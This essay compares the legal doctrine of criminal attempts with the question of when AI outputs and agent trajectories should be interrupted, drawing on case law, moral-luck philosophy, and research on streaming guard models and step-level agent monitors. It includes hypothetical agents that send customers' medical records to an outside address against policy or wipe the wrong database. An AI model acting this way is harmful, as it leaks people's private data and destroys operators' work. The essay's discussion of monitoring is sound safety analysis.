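# When an unfinished AI output becomes harmful, and what the law of attempts suggests

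## What is an unfinished crime, and why compare AI outputs with it?

An inchoate offence is a crime of starting, preparing or encouraging another crime, whether or not anyone completes that other crime. For example, someone plans a bank robbery and drives to the bank with masks and guns, but security guards keep him out of the building. Nobody has lost any money, but CALI's *Inchoate Offenses*, a chapter of an American criminal law casebook, gives almost exactly this example and concludes that the driver may be guilty of attempted bank robbery. The chapter calls such offences crimes of "beginning-but-not-finishing".

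AI systems also produce unfinished things. A chatbot writes its answer a word or a piece of a word at a time, and an AI agent (a program that uses a model to carry out a task through many small actions) may take hundreds of steps before it reports back. Either can be well on the way to something harmful before anything harmful has happened. Whoever runs the system then has to decide, as courts and police officers do with the man outside the bank, how much must happen before it counts as a wrong and how much must happen before someone may step in.

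Unfinished crimes are a useful comparison mainly because lawyers have long argued, using real cases, about when an unfinished act becomes a crime. They still have no tidy answer. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Attempt* (2025), an overview for the US Congress, attempt became a crime of general application only in the 19th century. In 1858 the treatise writer Joel Prentiss Bishop complained that no legal topic was "less understood by the courts, or more obscure in the text-books".

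The Model Penal Code, a model statute from 1962 that most American states use as a guide, classes three offences as inchoate, or unfinished: attempt, conspiracy (agreeing with others to commit a crime) and solicitation (asking someone else to commit one). Attempt bears most directly on AI outputs. An attempt is conduct that aims at a crime and has gone far enough past preparation to be punishable, though the crime was not completed. The general law of attempts does not punish preparation, meaning the earlier steps. Legal tests differ on where preparation ends and an attempt begins.

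*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) illustrates two ways an attempt can fall short. A short-sighted assassin shoots and misses, while the police catch a slow one as he is still taking aim. The first assassin took every step he had planned, but the second still had to fire, and nobody can know for certain that he would have. Half-written answers and half-run tasks are mostly like the slow assassin's case, which is the harder of the two to judge.

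### The conduct element and the mental element

Serious crimes generally have two parts. The conduct element (*actus reus*) is what the accused must have done, and the mental element (*mens rea*) is what the accused must have intended or known. An attempt needs both, but because the conduct is incomplete, the case depends more on what the person intended. In English law, for example, a person can commit the full offence of criminal damage recklessly, by knowingly taking an unreasonable risk with someone else's property. But according to *Inchoate offences*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, a person is guilty of *attempted* criminal damage only if they intended the damage, and recklessness about it is not enough.

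An American case that CALI reprints shows how little a person can do and still be convicted of an attempt. In 1973 an undercover officer in a San Antonio bar asked Roy Mandujano for an ounce of heroin. Mandujano asked for $650 in advance, took the money and left. About an hour later he came back without any heroin and returned the cash. A jury convicted him of attempting to distribute heroin, he received fifteen years, and the appeal court upheld the conviction. The jurors counted asking for the money and taking it as an act towards the crime, though they did not find it proved that he had earlier made a series of phone calls to find a supplier.

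Both the intention and the conduct are required. The Congressional Research Service notes that American federal courts do not punish a bare intention, and CALI describes a recurring worry that inchoate offences come close to "thought crimes". Under the English statute, as Ashton reads it, the person must have started to carry out the plan. Conduct without the intention, such as driving to a bank with no plan to rob it, is usually not a crime.

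### How an AI output comes to be half-finished

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an engineer's account of OpenAI's coding agent, describes the steps. Software converts the user's request into a list of numbers, each standing for an entry in the model's vocabulary. The model then generates new tokens incrementally, and the software turns them back into words as they come. Each token depends on the request and on every token before it. If the complete answer is t₁, t₂, … tₙ, then at step *i* only the tokens up to tᵢ exist. These tokens are called the *prefix*.

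The rest of an output is sometimes partly settled before the model writes it, though. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers looked inside the company's model Claude as it completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". They found candidate rhymes, including "rabbit", active inside the model before it had written the first word of the second line, although they had expected it to pick a rhyme only at the end of that line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" concept, the line ended in "habit" instead. So a prefix can have a likely ending that a person reading the words so far would not see.

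The way the company delivers an answer determines whether anyone reads it before it is finished. Long answers take time to generate, so many applications show the beginning while the model is still generating the rest, a practice called streaming. OpenAI's *Streaming responses*, a guide for software developers, warns that partial answers "may be more difficult to evaluate". Developers can also request moderation scores, which rate an output for harmful content, but those arrive only after the output is complete.

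The guide's sample output happens to show why partial answers are hard to judge. It is an old joke delivered in fragments, and after four of them the user has seen "Why don't scientists trust". The next word is "atoms" (because they make up everything), but if it had been "vaccines", the same four words would have begun medical misinformation. A prefix that could lead to either a harmless or a harmful ending is a *dual-use prefix*.

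Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, describe the drawbacks of checking only finished answers. A company can display the text as it is generated and withdraw it if the check fails, but by then the user has already read the harmful part. Holding everything back until the check is done makes every user wait, including the great majority who asked for nothing dangerous. Li and colleagues propose checking the text while it is being generated and cutting it off midway if necessary, which means judging a prefix, the part of the answer written so far. This is typically done with a guard model, a separate model that judges another model's text or actions and can stop them.

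An AI agent can have effects before its output is finished. In the loop that Bolin describes, the model returns either a final message for the user or a request to use a tool, for instance to list the files in a folder. The software carries out each request, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again, until the model returns a final message. The full record of actions and results is the agent's *trajectory*, and its prefix is the part that has happened so far. Some of those actions change files on the user's machine. A company can harmlessly discard half a paragraph that nobody has read, but deleting half a trajectory does not reverse the effects it has already had.

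### Attribution and intervention

Two questions about an unfinished crime or AI output are easy to confuse. The question of *attribution* is whether it is already a wrong and, if so, whose. The question of *intervention* is whether someone may stop it now. A robbery that never happened shows how much the answers can differ.

In *Regina v Campbell*, decided by the English Court of Appeal in 1991, police saw a man lurking near a sub-post office in a crash helmet and sunglasses. He went away and came back with an imitation gun and a threatening note for the cashier. Officers arrested him within a yard of the post office, and he admitted that he had meant to rob it. A jury convicted him of attempted robbery, but the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction because it held that his acts were mere preparation. He had not gone in, approached the counter or threatened anyone, and in Lord Justice Watkins's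 words "a number of acts remained undone".

The officers could still have been right to stop Campbell before he reached the counter. Under the current wording of the *Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984*, which is later than Campbell's arrest, a constable may arrest without a warrant "anyone who is about to commit an offence", or anyone the constable reasonably suspects of being about to. The arrest must also be necessary for one of a list of reasons, which include preventing injury or loss of property. A constable today could therefore lawfully stop a man in Campbell's position, even though a court could properly find him not guilty of the attempt. The casebook's bank robber, who also never got through the door, may well be guilty in America, but that difference hardly matters to the guards and officers on the spot, who have good reason to stop both men.

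Conversely, Ashton's short-sighted assassin has committed an attempt as soon as he misses, but if he has no second bullet, there may be nothing left to interrupt.

AI systems further complicate attribution because the law does not treat a machine as a wrongdoer. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, points out that an AI agent lacks legal personhood and, in law, any mind that could be guilty, so when one orchestrates a crime it is unclear who, if anyone, is responsible. An operator can still cut off an answer without first deciding whether the fault lay with the user, the developer or nobody.

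Recent work on agents builds the separation into its definitions. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *StepSafe*, trained a monitor that examines each action an agent proposes, before the action runs, and returns one of three verdicts: continue, ask for clarification, or stop. To teach it timing they recorded three points in every unsafe trajectory:

- the *signal* (s), the first step at which the risk is visible from the prefix;
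- the *boundary* (b), the step that commits the violation;
- the *last preventable step* (h), the last one at which stopping still prevents the harm.

The order is always s ≤ b ≤ h, though two or all three may fall on the same step, and Gu and colleagues treat intervention as justified at every step from s to h. Suppose an agent drafts an email that contains customers' medical records, enters an outside address, schedules the message against company policy, and then does other work until the message goes out. The signal of risk (s) appears when the agent enters the address, and the violation (b) occurs when it schedules the message. Someone can still cancel the message until it goes out, so the last preventable step (h) comes just before then. Between s and b, there is reason to intervene but no violation yet, which is roughly Campbell's situation. Between b and h, the violation has occurred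 but the harm is still avoidable.

The early steps may prove nothing by themselves. Walking towards a post office is ambiguous until somebody notices that the person has a gun. Similarly, an agent compiling an authorised report also has to open the records, and a monitor that stopped it there would block legitimate work. When Gu and colleagues generated new unsafe trajectories for training, they paired each with a harmless one that had the same goal and prefix but differed in one detail, such as a permission or a recipient.

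### Three candidate thresholds

An *intervention threshold* is the point at which someone has enough reason to interrupt, whether or not anyone is to blame. There are three main candidates.

Under a **completed harm** rule, we interrupt only after some harm has occurred, for example once the cashier has handed over the money, the user has read the dangerous instructions, or the agent has deleted the files. At that point, we can only prevent further harm.

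Under a **likely harm** test, an AI output should be interrupted once the prefix (the output so far) and the circumstances make harm probable enough. The worse the harm would be, the less probable it has to be. The test doesn't require anyone to have intended the harm.

**Evident intent.** Interrupt once words or conduct make a harmful aim plain, even if the harm is still remote.

Evident intent, likely harm and completed harm often arise at different moments, and sometimes in different cases altogether. When Campbell was a yard from the door, his aim was evident and harm was likely, but the harm never happened. An agent that has misread an instruction and is about to wipe the wrong database is likely to cause harm, although there is no bad purpose. A user who announces a hopeless scheme to poison a city's water has made their intent evident but is unlikely to cause much harm.

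### Limits of the comparison

Unlike a criminal court, which judges and punishes people after the fact, a filter on an AI system acts in real time and punishes nobody. Mandujano's jury had to be sure beyond reasonable doubt because fifteen years of a man's life depended on the verdict. A user whom a filter interrupts by mistake loses an answer, which is annoying and occasionally serious, but much less serious than prison. Some of the law's caution about unfinished conduct comes from the severity of punishment, above all the fear of punishing people for their thoughts, and that part of the caution doesn't automatically apply to filters.

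Other differences make the filter's position worse. A court looks back on events that are over, and it may have a confession, as it did in Campbell's case, or physical evidence such as a gun and a note. A filter has the prefix, whatever context its operator supplies, and very little time. Courts also see only people whom the police and prosecutors have already singled out, whereas a filter checks everyone's requests, most of them innocent, so even a low rate of false alarms can mean many wrongly interrupted users.

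The constable outside the post office is a closer model for deciding when to intervene than the judge who later hears the case, because the constable acts before the event, on reasonable suspicion, and leaves the question of guilt to others. The comparison is still loose, since an arrest takes away someone's liberty and needs a correspondingly strong justification, while pausing an agent to ask who an email's recipient is causes a delay of a few seconds.

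## Where does the law draw the line between preparation and attempt?

A court deciding whether someone attempted a crime can consider how much he still had to do when he stopped or the police stopped him. Or it can consider how much he had already done and how clearly that shows what he meant to do. Judges, scholars and legislators have devised about ten tests along these lines, and the same conduct can be an attempt under one and mere preparation under another. All of the tests define the conduct element, and most leave the prosecution to prove the intention separately, for instance with a confession.

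None of the tests gives a sharp boundary. CALI quotes the American judge Learned Hand, who wrote in a 1950 spying case that there "is, and obviously can be, no definite line".

### The last act

Under the *last act* test, a person attempts a crime only once he has done everything that depended on him. The classic case is *R v Eagleton*, from the 1850s. A baker supplied underweight loaves to the poor of an English parish and told its relieving officer that the weight was right. The officer credited his account, but the parish had not yet paid him. Nine judges held that he had attempted to obtain the money, because getting the credit was "the last act, depending on himself, towards the payment of the money". If he had still needed to produce vouchers or make out another account, they would have thought the credit too remote from the payment. The Crown Court in Northern Ireland quotes this passage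 in *The King v Sean Farrell and Ciaran Maguire* (2025), along with Lord Diplock's 1978 version of the test, under which the offender "must have crossed the Rubicon and burnt his boats".

The rule is fairly clear, and it leaves people free to change their minds until the end. But it means that if police step in early enough to prevent a crime, the suspect usually can't be convicted of attempting it. Justice Mosk of the California Supreme Court objected in 1983 that the law of attempts would have little function if nobody could invoke it "until the trigger was pulled, the blow struck, or the money seized".

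Hand had rejected the rule for similar reasons. In his case, the police arrested a woman named Coplon with classified documents in her handbag before she could pass them to a foreign citizen, and the court held that her preparation had become an attempt. According to CALI, most American courts came to treat the last act as sufficient but not necessary to prove an attempt.

### Nearness to the crime

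The *proximity* tests relax the rule by requiring only conduct close to the crime, not the final act. Under the *physical proximity* test, the conduct must lead directly towards the completed crime or amount to the beginning of it. Under the *dangerous proximity* test, which the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes made influential, courts consider how serious and how probable the crime was as well as how near. The more serious and probable the crime, the earlier a court may find an attempt.

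Holmes applied this thinking in *Commonwealth v Peaslee*, a Massachusetts case of 1901. Peaslee had arranged combustible materials in a building so that they needed only a light. He offered to pay a young man who worked for him to light them, but the man refused. Later the two drove towards the building, but about a quarter of a mile away Peaslee said he had changed his mind. Holmes wrote that preparation may be an attempt if it comes very near to the crime, even if the person would still need a further effort of will to finish. The court set the conviction aside because the charge did not mention Peaslee's request to the young man.

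New York's leading case is *People v Rizzo* (1927). Charles Rizzo and three other men, two of them armed, drove around looking for a man named Rao, who was supposed to be carrying a payroll of about $1,200. They tried the bank and several building sites without finding him. Two policemen had been following them, and they arrested all four as Rizzo ran into a building. New York's highest court held that this was not attempted robbery, because the gang had never found anyone to rob. It nevertheless praised the police for "excellent work", so it thought the intervention right and the conviction wrong. (Only Rizzo had appealed. The judges could not free the other three, and suggested that the district attorney take their cases to the governor.)

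Two later New York drug cases, both in CALI, clarify what nearness means. In *People v Warren* (1985), buyers and sellers agreed in a hotel room to exchange about half a pound of cocaine hours later in another part of town. At the time of the arrests, the sellers did not have enough cocaine or the buyers enough money. The court found no attempt. In *People v Acosta* (1993), the defendant let a courier into his home, examined the cocaine and sent it back because the quality was poor. The court found an attempt because the only step left was for him to accept the cocaine.

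In the law of attempts, how close someone is to committing a crime has little to do with physical distance. An American court held in 1940 that a man was already attempting to bring liquor into Kansas when he loaded his car and set off. In *MS* (2021), a child abduction case, a defence lawyer argued by analogy that nobody could attempt a murder from 85 miles away. The English Court of Appeal replied that distance matters more for some crimes than for others, and that a parent may begin an abduction a long way from the port or airport.

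The dangerous proximity test is the closest to the *likely harm* threshold for intervention, because both weigh the probability of harm against its seriousness, although a court applying the test also needs proof of intention. The Congressional Research Service considers that Holmes's view still prevails in practice in American federal courts: the greater the harm, the further an act can be from completion and still count as an attempt. The drawback is that a person planning a crime can't tell in advance how near is too near. This matters less for prevention than for punishment, because nobody owes a would-be robber precise notice of when the police will intervene.

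### Missing pieces and changes of mind

Under the *indispensable element* test, the accused has not committed an attempt while he still lacks control of something the crime requires, such as a weapon or a key. Roy Mandujano, who took $650 for heroin and came back without any, argued similarly that nobody can attempt to distribute a drug he does not possess. The court disagreed, saying that proof that his supplier existed and had heroin for sale would have helped the prosecution but was not essential.

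The test would explain *Warren*, where both sides were short of what they needed. However, it can make guilt depend on the order in which someone takes the steps of a crime. A poisoner who buys the poison months ahead may have everything he needs before he has seriously begun, while one who is already at the victim's table still lacks the poison if he is waiting for an accomplice to bring it.

Under another approach, the *probable desistance* test, conduct is an attempt if it would have ended in the crime in the ordinary course of events, without outside interruption. This fits the reason for worrying about unfinished crimes quite well, but courts are badly placed to predict whether the accused would have gone through with the crime.

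*State v Disanto*, a South Dakota case of 2004, shows the difficulty. Rocco Disanto told an undercover officer posing as a contract killer that the murder of his former fiancée was "a go". Less than three hours later he rang an intermediary, invented a story about the police and asked to put the plan on hold. His lawyers called this abandonment, the prosecution called it postponement, and both readings fit the recording. (Whether a genuine change of heart should excuse someone is a separate matter, called renunciation.)

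Under the *abnormal step* test, an attempt begins when someone goes past the point where a normal citizen would think better of it and stop. The court doesn't have to predict what this particular defendant would have done. But most citizens would stop long before buying the masks, so the test may cover almost any preparation for a serious crime.

### Conduct with only one likely purpose

Under the *unequivocality* test, an act is an attempt only if the act itself is sufficient evidence of the criminal intention behind it. The New Zealand judge John Salmond gave the best-known statement of this test in *R v Barker* (1924). In his standard example, a man who buys matches to burn a haystack has not attempted arson, because people buy matches for many reasons. If he takes them to the haystack and lights one there, his purpose is much plainer.

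In 1934, the Cambridge criminal lawyer J. W. C. Turner compared judging an attempt to watching a film that shows what the accused did but gives no clue to his intentions. If someone suddenly stops the film and there is only one reasonable answer to where the story was going, the accused has committed an attempt. A dual-use prefix poses much the same problem, because a reader has to judge from unfinished text where it was going.

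The test strongly protects people from being punished for their thoughts, since a confession cannot turn an innocent-looking act into a crime. But applied strictly, it is too demanding. A man who strikes a match beside a haystack may only want to light his pipe, so under it he would not be guilty of an attempt even if he had written to a friend that he meant to burn the haystack. New Zealand's legislature later provided that an act can be an attempt without unequivocally showing the intention.

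*Johnston v R*, a New Zealand decision described in a textbook update from Oxford University Press (2018), takes a more moderate position. The court held that clear evidence of intention does not turn mere preparation into an attempt, but knowing the plan lets a court say "with greater certainty" which of the two an act is. This seems logically right to me, since nobody can tell how many steps remain without knowing the plan.

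### The substantial step

Most American states now use some version of the *substantial step*, from section 5.01 of the Model Penal Code. Under paragraph (1)(c), a person attempts a crime by purposely taking a substantial step in a course of conduct that he plans to end in the crime. The court takes the circumstances as he believed them to be. The step must also be "strongly corroborative of the actor's criminal purpose", which means that it must strongly support the other evidence of what he intended. Section 5.01(2) gives examples:

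- lying in wait for the intended victim, searching for them or following them;
- luring the victim, or trying to, to the place where the crime is to happen;
- reconnoitring that place;
- unlawfully entering a building, vehicle or enclosure where the crime is to happen;
- possessing materials for the crime that are specially designed for unlawful use, or that can serve no lawful purpose of the person in the circumstances;
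- possessing, collecting or making materials at or near the scene, if that serves no lawful purpose of the person;
- asking an innocent person to carry out part of the crime.

These examples are not automatically attempts, but if one strongly corroborates the criminal purpose, a judge may not rule it insufficient as a matter of law, and the jury decides. Even so, the list moves the line much earlier. Rizzo's gang was "searching for" its victim, so a jury applying the Code could have convicted him.

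A federal appeal court applied the test in *United States v Jackson* (1977). A group of would-be robbers drove to a Brooklyn bank with sawn-off shotguns, looked it over and postponed the robbery for a week. Before they returned, one of them was arrested for something else and told the FBI about the plan. The others came back, noticed agents watching and drove away, but the agents stopped their car and found guns, masks and handcuffs. The court upheld convictions for two attempted robberies, one for each visit, although nobody had entered the bank with a weapon on either day.

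The test mainly concerns how well the defendant's conduct so far confirms his purpose, but federal judges have also continued to consider what was likely to happen next. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2023 decision, *United States v Ferguson*, that compared four earlier cases. In all four, the defendants had finished planning, had the means to commit the crime and meant to do it soon, and in three the crime was a day or less away. A 2024 decision, *United States v Peoples*, comes close to the probable desistance test by requiring something that makes it reasonably clear that the defendant would have finished if he had not been interrupted or made a mistake.

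The wording of the test may matter less than lawyers suppose. CALI reports experiments by Avani Mehta Sood (2019) in which people acting as jurors read "substantial step" more narrowly than "dangerous proximity", the reverse of what the Code's drafters intended. In *Acosta*, the trial judge had given the jury the substantial step test by mistake, and neither side objected. Sood also found that participants tended to judge a Muslim defendant more harshly than a Christian one, even when she had written the facts to suggest that he was innocent. Sood's cases were hypothetical, but her results point to a risk in any test that relies heavily on inferring someone's purpose.

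### The English rule: more than merely preparatory

In England and Wales, section 1 of the *Criminal Attempts Act 1981* requires "an act which is more than merely preparatory to the commission of the offence", done with intent to commit it. The judge decides whether the evidence could support a finding that the act went that far, and the jury decides whether it did. The Law Commission, the official body that recommends law reform, had advised against both a last act test and a test of proximity.

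The Court of Appeal explained the new wording in *R v Gullefer*. A man who had bet £18 on a greyhound race climbed onto the fence in front of the dogs and waved his arms, hoping the organisers would declare "no race" so that he could recover his stake. The court quashed his conviction for attempted theft because he had not yet started on the theft itself. It said that Parliament had chosen a "midway course" between requiring the last act and older, looser definitions, and that an attempt begins when the defendant "embarks upon the crime proper".

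In *R v Jones* (1990), a clearer case, the defendant bought a shotgun, shortened and loaded it, disguised himself and went to a school where he would find his victim. The court regarded all of that as preparation. He then got into the victim's car and pointed the loaded gun at him. His lawyers argued that he still had to remove the safety catch, put his finger on the trigger and pull it, but the court held that a jury could convict him of attempted murder.

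By contrast, the court in *Regina v Campbell* found no attempt, although the armed man was within a yard of the post office. Lord Justice Watkins thought it extremely unlikely that someone could be guilty of an attempt before he had "gained the place" where he could carry out the offence.

Reaching the scene of the intended crime is not always enough for an attempt. In *R v Geddes* (1996), a man entered a school with a large kitchen knife, rope and masking tape in a rucksack, and the evidence suggested that he had hidden in a lavatory cubicle. The court accepted that his intention was clear, but quashed his conviction for attempted false imprisonment because he had not approached or spoken to any pupil. This is probably the most uncomfortable result in the English cases, and critics complained that it had brought back the last act test.

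The Court of Appeal in Northern Ireland rejected that reading in *The Queen v Michael Anthony Stone* (2011). Northern Ireland has the same statutory wording, and the judges applied the test from *Geddes* of whether the offender had moved from planning and preparation to "execution or implementation". Stone had gone to the parliament building at Stormont, near Belfast, to kill two politicians. He lit the fuse of a bomb in the entrance hall as a diversion, and guards overpowered him before he got near either man. Lighting the fuse was enough for an attempt because it was part of carrying out the plan. The judges left open whether any earlier act would also have been enough.

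The 2025 ruling of the Crown Court in Northern Ireland places the start of an attempt earlier. In 2015 a police officer saw Sean McVeigh crouching under a car with a bomb. She banged on her window and he ran. He had not attached the bomb, and according to an explosives expert he still had to set three switches. Two other men accused of helping him argued that there had been no attempted murder for them to assist. The judge refused to dismiss the charge. In his view McVeigh was executing his plan when he got out of a vehicle with the bomb, "and particularly" when he was under the car. The judge called *Geddes* and some other decisions narrow and arguably inconsistent with recent ones.

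The rulings are hard to reconcile. McVeigh under the car had plainly "gained the place", so that part of the ruling fits *Campbell*, but McVeigh stepping out of his vehicle looks much more like Campbell getting off his motorcycle. The most likely difference is how the judges described the plan, or possibly how dangerous it was, though the statute doesn't mention danger. A summary of *Christopher John Moore v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2010) by LCCSA, an association of London criminal solicitors, gives a reasonable working version of the rule: the conduct must be close enough to the final act to count, as a matter of common sense, as part of carrying out the plan.

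### The German rule

Section 22 of the German Criminal Code combines the offender's own plan with an outward test. A person attempts an offence if, according to his own conception of the deed, he immediately sets about (*unmittelbar ansetzt*) bringing about its legal elements. German courts ask whether he has crossed the mental threshold of "now it begins" and whether, in his plan, no essential intermediate steps remain.

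In a case from 1975, masked men with a pistol rang the doorbell of a petrol station attendant's home, meaning to attack whoever opened the door. Nobody answered. Germany's Federal Court of Justice found an attempted robbery, because under their plan the attack would have followed at once. Campbell would probably not have been guilty in Germany, because he still had to go in and walk to the counter, and those are probably essential steps.

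### One plan under every test

Suppose a man decides to burn down a rival's warehouse. On Monday he tells a friend. On Tuesday he walks round the building and notes when the guard leaves. On Wednesday he buys petrol and a lighter. On Thursday night he drives there, cuts through the fence, pours petrol over the door and puts the lighter to it, but the petrol doesn't catch. The friend tells the police everything, so nobody doubts his intention.

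The end of this story closely resembles *R v Litholetovs* (2002), an English case in which a man poured petrol over his victim's door and the police arrested him nearby with a cigarette lighter. The Court of Appeal upheld his conviction for attempted arson, although he had made no move to light anything. The other entries below are estimates, and a court could reasonably disagree with several of them.

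| Test | Main direction | Earliest likely attempt | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last act | Forward | He puts the lighter to the petrol | Nothing more depends on him |
| Physical proximity | Forward | He pours the petrol | The burning has in effect begun |
| Dangerous proximity | Forward | He cuts the fence; earlier if people are asleep inside | Serious harm is near and probable |
| Indispensable element | Forward | He gets through the fence | Until then he has no access to the building |
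| Probable desistance | Forward | He cuts the fence | He would probably now finish, though this is a guess |
| Abnormal step | Back | He sets off with the petrol, perhaps earlier | A normal citizen would have stopped by then |
| Unequivocality | Back | He pours the petrol | Until then he might be a burglar |
| Substantial step | Back | He inspects the building on Tuesday | Reconnoitring is on the list, and the friend's evidence explains it |
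| More than merely preparatory | Both | He pours the petrol, perhaps when he enters the yard | He is carrying out the plan |
| German section 22 | Forward, on his own plan | He pours the petrol, if he means to light it at once | No essential step comes in between |

The tests place the start of the attempt anywhere from Tuesday's walk to the flame on Thursday night. The earliest result depends heavily on the friend's evidence. Without it, the walk round the warehouse proves almost nothing and would not be an attempt even under the Model Penal Code. The forward-looking tests also need evidence of the plan, because a court cannot work out what the man had left to do without knowing what he intended. Only the unequivocality test can largely do without such evidence, so it is not met until the petrol is on the door.

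### Making the early step a crime in itself

A legislature can punish earlier conduct without stretching the law of attempts by creating a separate offence that is complete as soon as someone takes the early step. Britain did this for terrorism in section 5 of the Terrorism Act 2006. A person commits the offence if he intends to commit acts of terrorism, or to help others commit them, and engages in *any* conduct in preparation for doing so. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment. Buying a battery could be enough, so guilt depends almost entirely on whether the prosecution can prove the intention.

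Possession offences work similarly. Section 6 of the Fraud Act 2006 makes it a crime to have an article for use in fraud, and "article" includes computer programs and electronic data. A person can commit this offence even if nobody receives a fraudulent email. American federal law contains comparable offences, which the Congressional Research Service calls "attempt-like", including making plates for counterfeiting and possessing drugs with intent to distribute them.

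The *Criminal Attempts Act 1981* contains a more modest example. It abolished an 1824 offence that had let the police arrest suspected persons for loitering with intent. But it also created the offence of vehicle interference, which covers anyone who tampers with a vehicle intending to steal it, steal from it or drive it away. The prosecution need not show which of the three the person intended, and the maximum sentence is three months.

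*Solicitation* can be complete as soon as one person asks another to commit a crime, but South Dakota had no general solicitation offence at the time of *Disanto*. Disanto had given an officer posing as a killer a photograph of his former fiancée, shown him her home, pointed her out and said that the murder was "a go". The state supreme court still reversed his convictions for attempted murder, because neither he nor the officer had taken any step in the killing itself. It acknowledged that the same acts could be enough for attempt under the Model Penal Code. The legislature enacted a general solicitation offence the following year.

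Threats are different because part of the harm is in the words. In England, section 16 of the Offences against the Person Act 1861 makes it a crime to threaten to kill someone while intending the listener to fear that the threat will be carried out, even if the speaker doesn't mean to kill anyone. Disanto met his former fiancée in the street on the day of the arrangement. When she said she supposed he was going to kill her, he answered, "Like a dog," and the jury convicted him of assault for that.

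Whether conduct is "unfinished" depends partly on the offence being considered. A threatening letter may be an early stage of a murder, but it is already a complete threat. Having phishing software may be both preparation for fraud and a complete possession offence. A piece of text can likewise be only a step towards one harm but enough on its own to constitute another.

Separate offences let a legislature name the dangerous step and set a lower penalty for it, but they also reach people who would never have gone on to do harm. Federal law sometimes also punishes an *attempt* to commit one of these early offences, which moves the line back a second time. In *United States v Farhane* (2011), a federal appeal court held that attempting to give material support to terrorists requires only a substantial step towards giving the support, even if the support itself is benign and the step does not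 lead towards an attack. CALI also notes the worry that such offences give police and prosecutors wide discretion, and that race may influence whom they consider dangerous.

### The Law Commission's proposal to split the offence

In 2007 the Law Commission proposed to resolve the confusion in English law by splitting the offence of attempt in two. *Attempt* would cover only people who had reached the last acts needed to commit the crime. A new offence of *criminal preparation* would cover earlier acts that were properly part of carrying out the plan, and would have the same maximum penalty as attempt. Geddes, waiting in the school with his knife and rope, could have been guilty of criminal preparation without a finding that he had attempted to imprison a child.

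The Council of Her Majesty's Circuit Judges (2008) agreed that problems in recent cases justified another look at the law of conspiracy and attempts. But the two-offence scheme drew much criticism. One objection was that courts would still have to draw a line, now between criminal preparation and preparation that was not criminal. The Law Commission dropped the scheme, and its final report in December 2009 left the basic test unchanged. According to the project's web page, *Conspiracy and Attempts*, the report's other recommendations "have been accepted but will not be implemented". The words "more than merely preparatory" therefore remain in force.

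## Why condemn something that has not yet hurt anyone?

Legal tests for attempt disagree partly because people disagree about what makes an attempt wrong. The man who pours petrol over his rival's warehouse door has so far damaged only a fence, yet almost everyone would blame him for more than that. Philosophers have three main explanations. On the *harm* view, results affect blame, so a failed crime is a lesser wrong than a successful one. On the *danger* view, the wrong lies in creating a risk, whether or not harm follows. On the *intent* view, the wrong lies in the will or choice that the act shows.

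### Two gunmen

David Lewis (1989), in *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance*, imagined two men, Dee and Dum, who each shoot at an enemy with equal malice and effort. Dee hits and gets the maximum penalty for murder, while Dum misses and gets a short sentence for attempted murder. Lewis could find no reason for the difference in any of the usual purposes of punishment. The men are equally wicked, so they deserve the same punishment. They are equally dangerous, so the public needs the same protection from both. Either would serve equally well as an example of what society abhors. The law also cannot deter success separately from the attempt, since "attempters make no separate choice about whether to succeed".

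The difference between Dee and Dum is an example of *moral luck*. Nagel (1979), in *Moral Luck*, used the term for cases where we judge someone for what they do even though a significant part of it depends on factors beyond their control. Such judgments conflict with most people's belief that nobody deserves blame for what they could not control, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* calls the Control Principle. A driver who has neglected his brakes will blame himself terribly if he kills a child who runs into the road, and hardly at all if no child appears. Similarly, a would-be murderer seems less guilty if a bullet-proof vest or a passing bird stopped the bullet.

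### The harm view

The harm view holds that we judge people for what they do, and that how things turn out is part of what they have done. Dee is more to blame than Dum because only Dee has killed a man. People can work out this verdict before they know the outcome, so it need not be just an emotional reaction to bad news. In Nagel's example, someone has left a baby in a running bath. While still rushing up the stairs, they know that they have done something awful if the baby has drowned, and have merely been careless if it has not.

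If an act's results affect how much blame it deserves, nobody can fully judge the act until the results are in. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* explains that Nagel wrote his paper as a commentary on one by Bernard Williams. Williams's best-known case is a partly fictional Gauguin, who leaves his family to paint in Tahiti without knowing whether he will become a good painter. While he is still on the boat, we can say whether the gamble was reasonable, but on Williams's account only success could justify it.

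The harm view has more trouble explaining why we blame Dum at all. Nagel observed that in cases of negligence and attempt, blame seems to match the *product* of the mental fault and the seriousness of the outcome. Taken literally, that would make Dum blameless, because he caused no harm and the product would be zero. A footnote in Lewis's article contains a better account. Dee violates his victim's rights not to be harmed and not to be endangered, while Dum violates only the second. This lets the harm view condemn failed attempts, but only by relying on part of the danger view.

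The main objection is that Dee controlled nothing that Dum did not. Defenders can reply that if the Control Principle rules out blame for results because they depend on luck, it threatens to rule out blame for everything else as well. According to Nagel, luck also affects people's characters, the situations they face and the causes of their choices. Many people in other countries might have behaved as badly as ordinary Germans did under the Nazis, but they never faced the test. Nagel also cites Joel Feinberg's point that a coughing fit can interfere with a decision as easily as with a shot.

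Lewis thought that this reply confuses two kinds of luck. If two people are equally corruptible and only one meets temptation, they end up acting differently, whereas Dee and Dum acted the same in every respect that was up to them. That seems a good answer, because a person can accept that luck helps to shape everyone's choices without letting it count again after the choice is made. Still, as Adam Smith noticed in the 18th century, hardly anyone judges particular cases that way, although nearly everyone agrees in the abstract that consequences should not affect merit.

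*Criminal Culpability and Moral Luck*, a legal paper from Oxford, offers a possible compromise. It holds that people are equally blameworthy whether or not the danger they create ends in a death, but that a death makes them culpable for a worse wrong, which the name of the crime should reflect. Dee would then be a murderer and Dum an attempted murderer, though both would be equally blameworthy.

### Punishment as a lottery

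Lewis also considered practical reasons for punishing success more heavily. One is that a man who has missed needs a reason not to fire again, but the law could provide that by punishing two attempts more than one. Another is that successful attempts tend to be more wholehearted, with better planning and more persistence. Lewis agreed that wholehearted attempts deserve more punishment but thought success was much too unreliable as a sign of them. Even if older criminals were more wholehearted on average, sentencing people by age would be unjust.

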